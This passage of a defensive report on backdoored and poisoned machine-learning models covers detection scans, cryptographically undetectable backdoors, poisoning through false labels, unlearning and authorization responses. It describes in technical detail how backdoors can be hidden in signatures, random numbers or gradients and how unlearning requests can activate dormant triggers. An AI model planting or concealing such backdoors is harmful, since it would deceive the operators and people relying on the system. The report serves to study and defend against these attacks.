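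Rejecting every flagged model would discard many good ones, so a flag should lead to a closer look. Trigger reconstruction helps because it produces a candidate trigger that the assessor can test. If adding a meaningless string to ordinary questions makes the model write insecure code every time, the assessor has a specific behavior to show the authorizing official. A second scanner can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes. In the example, an independent scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of flagged models that have a backdoor to about 27%, but a natural trojan could make both scanners flag a clean model.

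### What may an assessor conclude from a clean scan?

In the example, five of the 94,910 models that pass have a backdoor, so a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000.

That calculation assumes that the 95% detection rate applies to the backdoors attackers actually use. If half of them are of a type the scanner can't detect at all, about one passing model in 1,800 has a backdoor, and the scan has reduced the risk by less than half. A capable attacker can read the published papers and choose a type that scanners miss. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test.

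An assessor may conclude that a particular version of a tool, run on weights with a particular hash, found no trigger of the types it looks for. The authorization package should name those types, give the tool's published error rates, and state the kinds and sizes of model on which those rates were measured. For a language model with 70 billion weights, the package should say that the largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion. A scan with Microsoft's tool would not be evidence about the vehicle classifier, so the assessor would need a method designed for images.

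The package should also list the tests that no one could run. The assessor needs the training data to filter it, and needs the weights to analyze them or use Microsoft's scanner. If the package omits these tests, the official could take the lack of findings to mean that someone had run them.

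## Why can no record or integrity check certify that a model has no backdoor?

A clean scan leaves some chance of a backdoor, and hashes, signatures and supply records can't remove it, because they show only where a file came from and whether it has changed. A backdoored file can come from a trusted source and never change. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of model, even a complete examination of the finished weights would not reveal a backdoor.

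### The approved copy may be the bad one

Suppose the air force unit hashes its engine-failure model every morning and compares the result with the hash it recorded at approval. The hashes would match even if the approved file already contained a backdoor.

The unit could compare the approved file with an earlier one, such as the file the developer signed, and then compare that file's hash with the developer's training record. Each comparison rules out tampering over a longer period. But the earliest file in the chain has no earlier file to be compared with, so somebody has to accept it for another reason.

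For a very small task, that reason could be a complete list of correct answers. Nobody has such a list for every possible set of engine readings, and a unit that had one wouldn't need the model.

Provenance records under SR-4 have a similar limit. They might correctly name the contractor that supplied the recordings and the six employees who labeled them, even if one of those employees mislabeled some on purpose. A unit that accepts the data because of these records is relying on trust in the contractor rather than any examination of the data.

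### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the same problem in ordinary software in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had altered a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into instructions a computer can run.

*Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* describes an altered compiler that added a backdoor to the login program when compiling it, which let Thompson into the system. When the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted the code for both of these steps into the copy. Thompson could then delete that code from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler would still contain the code.

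Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral that reading source code, however carefully, can't make it safe to run a program from someone you don't trust. David Wheeler's later PhD dissertation set out a countermeasure. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. Any bit-for-bit difference between that output and the suspect compiler exposes the trick.

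That countermeasure needs source code that people can read and a translation they can repeat exactly. A model's weights have neither. Their nearest equivalent to source code is the training data, the training program, its settings and its random numbers. But the data only gives examples and doesn't specify what the model will do with each input, as source code does for a program. Nobody can read 260 billion tokens, and a reader would still have to work out what the model learned from them. Training the model again may also produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with anything, so a mismatch would be little evidence of tampering.

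### A trigger that works like a signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a dishonest company that trains a model for a client could hide a backdoor from every practical test. They considered classifiers with two possible answers, 1 and −1, and defined the attack as follows:

- The honest training procedure produces a classifier h.
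- The attacker's procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n², as the model gets larger.

The definition has two versions because testers' access varies. In the black-box version, they can only submit inputs and read the answers, as with a hosted model. In the white-box version, they have the complete model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that this includes every weight and the training data.

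For black-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures:

1. The attacker creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures.
2. Beside the original classifier, the attacker adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the added component changes the answer. Otherwise the original classifier answers as usual.
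4. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part and writes the signature into the other part.

In the engine system, the signature could be in the last decimal places of several hundred sensor readings, where it would look like ordinary noise.

To find the backdoor by trying inputs, a tester would have to forge a signature. Suppose a random guess succeeds once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, a common security target. A tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of triggering the backdoor. Even someone who captured several triggered inputs could not use them to make a new one.

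The proof covers less when the tester has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature-checking component, so an expert might notice it, but even that expert could not produce an input that triggers it. For some signature schemes, the component fits in four layers, which a large network could easily accommodate.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. It adjusts weights by following the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. The researchers proved that an attacker can rewrite any network so that this gradient is always zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. The rewritten network has one extra layer and is modestly larger. An owner trying to teach the model something new would probably find the lack of change suspicious, but one fine-tuning only as a precaution might not notice.

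### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It concerns random Fourier features, a method in which the computer chooses the first layer of weights at random and never trains it. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here the gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker runs the required training program on the client's own data and tampers only with the random number generator. The tampered generator produces gᵢ that look random but line up with a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum and the answer.

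To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the attacker's numbers from truly random ones. That is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in certain lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on this lattice problem being hard. If it is, every efficient test, including statistical filters, will fail, even if the tester has the weights and the training data.

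Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a simple and common type of unit. It relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Neither white-box construction describes modern image classifiers or language models, which have many layers, nearly all of them trained. The Fourier version's trigger is also easy to copy because it is the same addition to every input. After a single use, anyone who had recorded the input before and after the trigger was added could learn the key.

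*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes the more serious criticism that someone without the key can efficiently find small changes that fool the Fourier classifier at least as well as the planted one does. Although the backdoor is well hidden, it therefore gives its owner no special power.

### Extensions to larger models

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixels of a photograph. The attacker plants a vector z that, when added to any input x, changes the input greatly but leaves the output almost the same. An attacker could use this to make a system that compares images mistake a prohibited item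 for a permitted one.

The disguise is statistical, so extra computing power doesn't help the tester, but the disguise is imperfect. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, the difference between honest and backdoored models is on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a difference of 0.1, which would let an ideal test guess correctly about 55% of the time instead of 50%.

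*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor that works with any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how. The paper also describes a version for language models that uses ideas from steganography, because text has no unimportant decimal places to hide a signature in. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the required form of obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. Even honest models would have to be obfuscated in this setting, which should make a buyer wary.

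Two papers from May 2026 study ordinary pretrained image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the original proof does not carry over to these models because it compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, and nobody knows the exact distribution of trained weights. The paper adapts the sparse PCA approach to these models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) hides its backdoor in the numbers a classifier computes internally, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence for it as experimental.

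The same paper on latent space describes earlier work by Draguns and colleagues, who built backdoors with cryptographic checks into the weights of transformer language models, the type in general use. No efficient tester can trigger those backdoors without the key, even with access to the weights. But a tester may still see that the model contains something unusual.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester may have | What the proof assumes |
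|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Models obfuscated after training | Weights | Secure obfuscation exists |
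| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | Nothing for the disguise; hard lattice problems to stop others from using the backdoor |

### Have recent results broken the assumptions?

A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to perform and hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that nobody has proved that any such function is hard to reverse. AI systems have solved several related problems in 2026, so any assumption that a function is hard to reverse needs checking against the news.

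In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic both posted proofs that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month. The undetectability proofs still hold, because they assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new algorithms still take longer than polynomial time.

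*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, applies the new method to lattice problems. The method's running time has an exponent of roughly N/√(log N), where N measures the size of the problem. For N = 65,536, that reduces the exponent from 65,536 to about 16,384, ignoring constants. The document finds no realistic problem size at which the method would beat existing attacks.

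Quantum computers are a separate concern. In August the cryptographer Daniel Simon posted a claimed quantum algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography, and three other researchers soon published a result against it. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reports that Simon revised the paper in October but that the critics had not withdrawn their result. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack found with unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat from the attack but warns against dismissing it.

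Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the NSA to advise moving to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Much of that cryptography relies on lattices, so the advice would be strange if the NSA thought someone had broken lattice-based schemes. The warning probably matters more for signed models, because a large quantum computer could break many of the signatures in use today.

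If someone found a fast lattice algorithm, testers could use it to detect the Fourier backdoor. The algorithm would not expose the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues designed, but other people could then exploit the same weakness. The signature construction could use a scheme that doesn't rely on lattices, since any one-way function is enough.

### Who could plant such a backdoor?

These theorems show that hidden backdoors can exist, but they don't estimate how common they are. An official can fairly argue that a rare and difficult attack should not block every downloaded model, and that argument supports accepting the risk for many systems. It doesn't justify certifying that a particular model is clean, because that claim would have to hold against skilled attackers as well as careless ones.

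The attacker's position in the supply chain also matters. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence a model only through its training labels cannot give a backdoor this kind of protection.

An attacker can install a backdoor through labels only if the training program learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from normal ones. A defender with as many labeled examples of both could run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the poisoned model to learn, and the attack fails.

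Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights matched the theory. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret was a full cryptographic key.

A labeling contractor therefore can't plant a signature-style backdoor in the engine model by mislabeling recordings, but a supplier who delivers finished weights can. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who control the training program's random numbers or who design the training inputs around a secret key.

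The result is of limited use before deployment because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and a unit that has never seen the trigger has none. These examples usually come from expert attack testing or from investigating an incident.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

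The starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 17 + 25 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which wraps around to 65. The user then asks for 77 + 65, which gives 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

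The method works because nobody can predict which questions the program will receive, so an attacker who rigged only the answer to 17 + 25 would gain nothing.

The researchers applied the idea to models that predict a number from a nearly linear relationship. To check the prediction for a particular input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from those two predictions to the original input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional false predictions. The defender needs no new labeled data.

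The method loses precision because extending a line magnifies errors. With n input values, the basic version requires the original model to be about 20n times as precise as the final answer. For an engine with 100 sensor readings, getting a result accurate to within one degree would require an original model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a degree on nearly all inputs. A better version loses less precision if the errors in the real data are harmless noise. Other versions handle polynomials and some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

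All these guarantees depend on the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the defender has to know something about in advance. A simple formula might approximate engine wear over a limited range, but nobody has one for telling an armored vehicle from a truck in a photograph, so the method offers no guarantee for the vehicle classifier.

Randomized smoothing has fewer requirements. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers, which defeats a trigger that depends on tiny changes. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn in both papers that an attacker can plan for it. The attacker can make the model wrong for every input near the chosen one, or use a trigger larger than the noise, such as a yellow square painted on a vehicle, which would still be visible in a slightly noisy photograph.

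### Checking each input as it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less than a clean model. In their version, the defender only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives, which would suit monitoring under SI-4. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and the usual distribution of inputs.
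2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the model's answer on the trigger, and on at most a small share ε of all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input, or the changed model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs that models of that type can label in every possible combination.

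The winning strategy is to train new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then take a majority vote of their answers on the input. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has less than a one-in-five chance of including an altered answer, so most of the new models will learn only the normal behavior. This works if 200,000 examples are enough to train a good model. The theorem usually can't guarantee that for large neural networks because they are far too flexible.

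Some models, such as decision trees, are easier to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long series. The defender can flag any input that takes too many questions. The proof assumes a single tree and uniformly random inputs, so it doesn't directly cover the large collections of trees that an engine-failure model might use, but it suggests a check that takes little compute.

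At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits, if secure obfuscation is possible. That result is especially discouraging because the game favors the defender by not letting the attacker choose the trigger. Real attackers do choose it, and the researchers show that allowing this in the game would make defense impossible. They also suggest that a defender who could see how the attacker built the model might find the trigger easily.

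### Proving how a model was trained

The most direct way to check a model against its training history is to repeat the training. This is costly and subject to small hardware differences. Reusing the developer's random numbers may also reproduce a backdoor hidden in them, while using fresh ones produces a different model, which the unit might as well deploy instead.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid the repetition. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone demonstrate that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. For a fine-tuned model, the process would work roughly like this:

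1. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to the dataset and the starting weights. These work like sealed envelopes, fixing the contents without showing them.
2. The developer trains the model and records the calculations.
3. A program turns the record into a short proof that the declared procedure, applied to the committed dataset, produced the final weights.
4. The buyer checks the proof and confirms that it refers to the delivered weights.

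An ordinary signed attestation depends on the honesty of whoever runs the training system. With this proof, a false statement would fail the check, so the developer could not secretly add a dataset, and nobody could edit the weights afterward without invalidating the proof.

Generating a proof of training takes far longer than checking it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) measured 16.8 seconds of proving for each training step on 2,048 tokens, using about 24 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours on one machine, while checking the combined proof took 0.13 seconds on a laptop. The developers limited the computation by training only a small add-on to the model. Proving an update to all the weights would take at least ten times as much work.

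Proving pretraining is much less practical. Even at the add-on's rate, one machine would need about 68 years to prove training on 260 billion tokens. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that a lack of memory can prevent a proof altogether. That study measured only the easier task of proving a model's answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proofs of training substantially harder because training runs for a long time, involves randomness and requires far more calculation.

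Some systems save effort by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a committed language model reaches a stated score on a public set of texts. A buyer could rely on the score without seeing the weights, but a backdoored model can reach the same score.

### Why poisoned data would still pass

A proof of training would also have to cover the random numbers, because the Fourier backdoor requires tampering only with them. A developer could run the declared program on the declared data, prove it, and still deliver a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) list three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the developer proves that they are genuine, or several independent servers generate them together. The air force unit could easily supply a starting number in its contract. But this remedy works best when the unit also specifies the training method, and most agencies hire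 developers because they need help choosing one.

Suppose the unit supplies the random numbers, the contractor supplies the engine recordings, and the developer proves every training step. The recordings still include the few hundred that the contractor's employee mislabeled. The commitment correctly identifies the dataset, the training program runs correctly on it, and the proof passes. The model still misses a failing bearing when the trigger is present, because correct training on those recordings produces that behavior.

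The proof would still have narrowed the search by ruling out the hidden signature check and the rigged random numbers, leaving the data as the only possible source of the backdoor. If the attacker could change only the labels, Kaneko's result means investigators could reconstruct the trigger rule once they had enough triggered recordings. Until then, the unit would have to find a few hundred false labels in a dataset that had passed every check.

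## What can be done when poisoning is discovered after authorization?

Sometimes a supplier catches a dishonest worker or an intruder months after a poisoned dataset has passed every check. Inventories and supply records can then help the owner trace where the poisoned data went, even though they could not keep it out.

Suppose the contractor that labeled the vehicle classifier's 40,000 pictures learns that someone changed labels using a stolen password. It rechecks 4,000 pictures chosen at random and finds 60 armored vehicles labeled "civilian truck", nearly all of them under camouflage netting. That implies about 600 false labels in the whole set, or 1.5%, though the true number could be anywhere from about 450 to 750. Three models in the field are affected:

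- the classifier itself
- a quantized copy that runs on the drones
- another unit's classifier, which that unit made by fine-tuning the first one on its own photographs

### From notice to recovery

| Step | Control | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the tampering | SR-8 | A supplier's duty to report it |
| Find the affected models | CM-8, SR-4 | Records of each model's datasets and base model |
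| Contain the problem | IR-4 | A procedure for handling incidents, and people assigned to carry it out |
| Keep the bad files from loading | SI-7(15), CM-14 | A signature check, to which the owner can add a list of revoked files |
| Return to an earlier version | CM-2(3) | Previously approved weights and settings |
| Rebuild the model | CP-9 | Backups, if they include the training data and code |
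| Track unfinished work | CA-5 | The plan of action and milestones |

Under SR-8, NIST lets the organization choose what suppliers must report, such as compromises, audit results or other information. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management* selects only compromises, so a cloud provider's supplier might not have to report an audit that found careless labeling. The unit's contract should also cover suspected compromises, or the contractor could wait for proof before reporting. A useful notice would give the dataset's version and hash, the affected records, and how the contractor found the false labels. The unit could estimate the total of 600 only because it knew the 4,000 pictures were a random sample.

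The first classifier's record names the dataset, but the second unit's record may list only the unit's own photographs. In that case, the base model entry in the second record is the only link to the poisoned labels. Searching for the first classifier's hash would also miss the quantized copy, which has a different hash. Enhancements SR-4(1) and SR-4(2) call for uniquely identifying the people and components in a supply chain, in enough detail to support an investigation after a compromise.

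DoD recommends storing models in a catalog where other teams can find and fine-tune them. DoD organizations also accept each other's authorization evidence, a practice called reciprocity, to avoid repeating tests. Both practices can spread a poisoned model, along with the evidence used to authorize it. The catalog should therefore record who copied each model, and the unit should notify every official who relied on its evidence.

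As part of its response under IR-4, the unit should review the classifier's past answers, since some of the "trucks" it reported under netting may have been armored vehicles. It can do this only if the system kept the pictures and answers. The unit should also quarantine the poisoned dataset instead of deleting it, because investigators need it as evidence and some repair methods require the poisoned examples.

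The signatures on the three models are still valid, but the unit can list the hashes of the bad files and have its loading software block them. Revoking the seller's certificate could also block its good models, and revocation doesn't help with a short-lived Sigstore certificate, which has already expired.

DoD's tables complicate recovery in two ways. First, they list both CM-2(3), which requires keeping previous versions, and SI-2(6), which requires removing them. An owner can satisfy both by deleting old weights from the operational system and keeping them in a protected archive. Second, the tables list CP-9, the backup control, only for deployment, so an owner who followed them literally might back up the finished classifier but not the data and code needed to retrain it.

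### When the lineage records are missing

If the air force had 40 image classifiers and no record of their training data, it would have to investigate all 40 instead of three. Comparing their weights with those of the known bad classifier could identify models derived from it, but not models trained separately on the same pictures. The notice at least suggests a trigger, so the owners could test every classifier on pictures of armored vehicles under netting.

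An owner who has the training data can also work backward from a wrong answer to find the poisoned examples. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method based on influence scores, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. The investigator alters the picture that the model got wrong and recalculates the scores. The scores of poisoned examples fall sharply, while those of clean examples do not fall consistently. Retraining without the flagged examples removed the effects of three attacks on image models. The method needs at least one picture that triggers the error, and it can't be used on a base model whose developer withholds the training data.

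### Rollback and retraining

Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest remedy if the unit has kept one. DoD notes that deploying models in containers, which package software with everything it needs to run, makes rollback easier. But the earlier version must predate the poison, and every version of this classifier was trained on the tampered dataset, so there is no clean one to restore. If the false labels had instead arrived in one of the unit's weekly updates, the previous week's weights might have been clean.

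Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples is the most reliable remedy if the unit can identify all of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when developers find only some. To plant a backdoor, they added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and gave all 500 the same label. They then retrained without the poisoned pictures they had identified. When they had identified less than 80% of them, retraining did not reduce the backdoor's effect at all, because the more than 100 poisoned pictures left in the data were enough to teach the model the backdoor again.

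Partial cleanup worked better on ordinary mislabeling. In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog pictures, and retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the errors. The unit's dataset resembles both experiments, because the attacker changed only labels but tied the changes to a trigger, so the unit should plan for the worse of the two results.

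Removing only the 60 confirmed examples would leave about 540 false labels. The pictures are genuine and only their labels are suspect, so the unit can keep them and have another company relabel all 40,000, starting with those labeled "civilian truck". It can then retrain the classifier on the corrected set. After that, it should quantize the new classifier for the drones, and the second unit should repeat its fine-tuning from the new version.

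### Further fine-tuning and machine unlearning

Retraining a small classifier is affordable, but retraining a large language model may not be. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts a finished model to behave as if it had never trained on certain examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier (ResNet-18) and a small language model (GPT-2), with 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data poisoned. The conditions were favorable because each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. No method removed every type of poison.

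The table shows the image classifier's accuracy on test pictures after availability poisoning and six of the methods.

| Remedy | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy of the model to forget the poison | 85.5% | 84.2% |
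| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Two methods that reverse the training steps on the poison | 10% | 10% |

Further training on clean data nearly matched full retraining here. It typically failed against targeted poisoning, but the model's overall accuracy stayed competitive, so an owner who checked only accuracy would think the repair had worked.

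Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and checked both on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples do, and in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. The netting attack probably works this way too, since few clean pictures show netting.

The researchers also designed a test for traces of the removed data. Before training, they added random noise ξ to some examples and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated

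I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

for each of those examples. Here g measures how the model's error changes with small changes to the original, noise-free input, ε is the size of the noise, and ⟨g, ξ⟩ measures how closely g and the noise line up. If the model retains nothing of the noise, I averages zero. A common privacy test suggested that most of the methods had worked on the image classifier, but this one still found traces after all of them. An agency can use the test only if it planted the noise before training.

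Later work has not overturned the result. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the owner had identified the poison and found that success varied significantly with attack type and settings. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that even when all the data is clean, an unlearned model can still be distinguished from a retrained one.

The unit has a harder problem because it has confirmed only about 10% of the false labels. Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the methods Goel and colleagues tested, shrinks the weights that matter much more to the flagged examples than to the rest. It removed the white-patch backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned pictures identified, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points and did not undo the effect of the swapped labels. This is probably because the backdoor depended heavily on a few weights, while the confusion between cats and dogs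 was spread across many.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the method's average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing methods as deteriorating rapidly when less than 80% of the manipulated data is known.

Removing data can also activate a backdoor. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describe backdoors that stay dormant until someone removes the effect of particular training examples. An attacker might therefore report those examples as poisoned to get them removed. The unit should confirm where a report came from, check the flagged examples itself and retest the model after removing them.

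A model repaired by unlearning may not stay repaired. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, 2025) reports that fine-tuning models on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that a leading unlearning method had supposedly removed. The experiment concerned dangerous knowledge, not poison, but it is a reason to repeat the backdoor tests whenever an unlearned model is retrained.

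For the vehicle classifier, the best remedy is to relabel the data and retrain the model. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary measure, combined with restrictions on use, for a model that is too expensive to retrain.

### The authorizing official's options

Relabeling and retraining could take weeks, and the official has to decide what happens to the three models in the meantime. The change in risk calls for a new authorization decision. Under DoD's guide, a system without adequate evidence can receive only a limited authorization, with conditions, and its deficiencies must go into the plan of action and milestones. A classifier approved based on a tampered dataset reasonably counts as a system without adequate evidence.

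| Option | How it could work here | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on use | Analysts use the classifier to sort pictures, but not to rule out a threat | Busy staff may go back to relying on it |
| Restricted inputs | The system sends any picture containing netting to a person | Fails if software misses the netting or there is another trigger |
| Second model or sensor | The system flags disagreements with an independent model or infrared camera | A model trained on the same labels may make the same mistake |
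| Human confirmation | A person checks the classifier's answers | Fails if the person checks the wrong answers |
| Suspension | Analysts identify vehicles themselves | Slower, so some pictures may go unexamined |

Requiring a person to confirm every "armored vehicle" before an attack protects civilians whose vehicles are misclassified as armored, but it does nothing about this backdoor. As with the labels, people would also have to check the "civilian trucks," preferably before seeing the classifier's answer.

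The official should suspend the classifier wherever a "civilian truck" label would end the search for a threat. Analysts could still use it to decide which pictures to examine first, as long as they eventually look at all of them. Suspending the engine-failure model after a similar report might be easier, because mechanics could return to inspecting and replacing parts on a fixed schedule.

These options work better if the unit prepares them in advance, and two controls that DoD's tables omit could help. SR-3(1) calls for a diverse set of suppliers, which could provide the second model. SI-17 calls for fail-safe procedures when listed failures occur, and the owner could include a credible report of poisoned training data in that list.

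The official also has to decide when to lift the restrictions, and DoD sets no universal standard for what evidence is sufficient. Ideally, the official would set the requirements on the day of the notice, before pressure builds to restore the system. They could include new labels from an independent company and a test on 300 pictures of armored vehicles under netting. If the retrained classifier mistakes none of them for trucks, the unit can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar pictures is below about 1%. The unit may have to stage some of the photographs.

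### Is a backdoor a security matter or a performance matter?

DoD's guide doesn't hold authorizing officials responsible for model performance, so a program manager could argue that testers should handle a model that mistakes an armored vehicle for a truck. This argument has some merit, because the wrong answer is the only symptom, and accidental labeling errors could cause it too.

DoD's threat table describes poisoning as a way to embed vulnerabilities that a trigger activates later, and the guide says that models need to be free of exploitable vulnerabilities. NIST holds authorizing officials "both responsible and accountable" for the security risks of operating a system, so they are responsible for the risk from a backdoor.

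Unlike ordinary errors, errors from a backdoor occur when an adversary chooses to trigger them. A classifier that is wrong on a random 1% of pictures may be good enough for many missions, but if that 1% consists of the pictures in which the enemy uses netting, the classifier could miss an entire armored column.

By this standard, a natural trojan is also a security problem. The plan of action and milestones should therefore list the netting error as a vulnerability, with a deadline and a person responsible for fixing it, even if investigators never find out who changed the labels.
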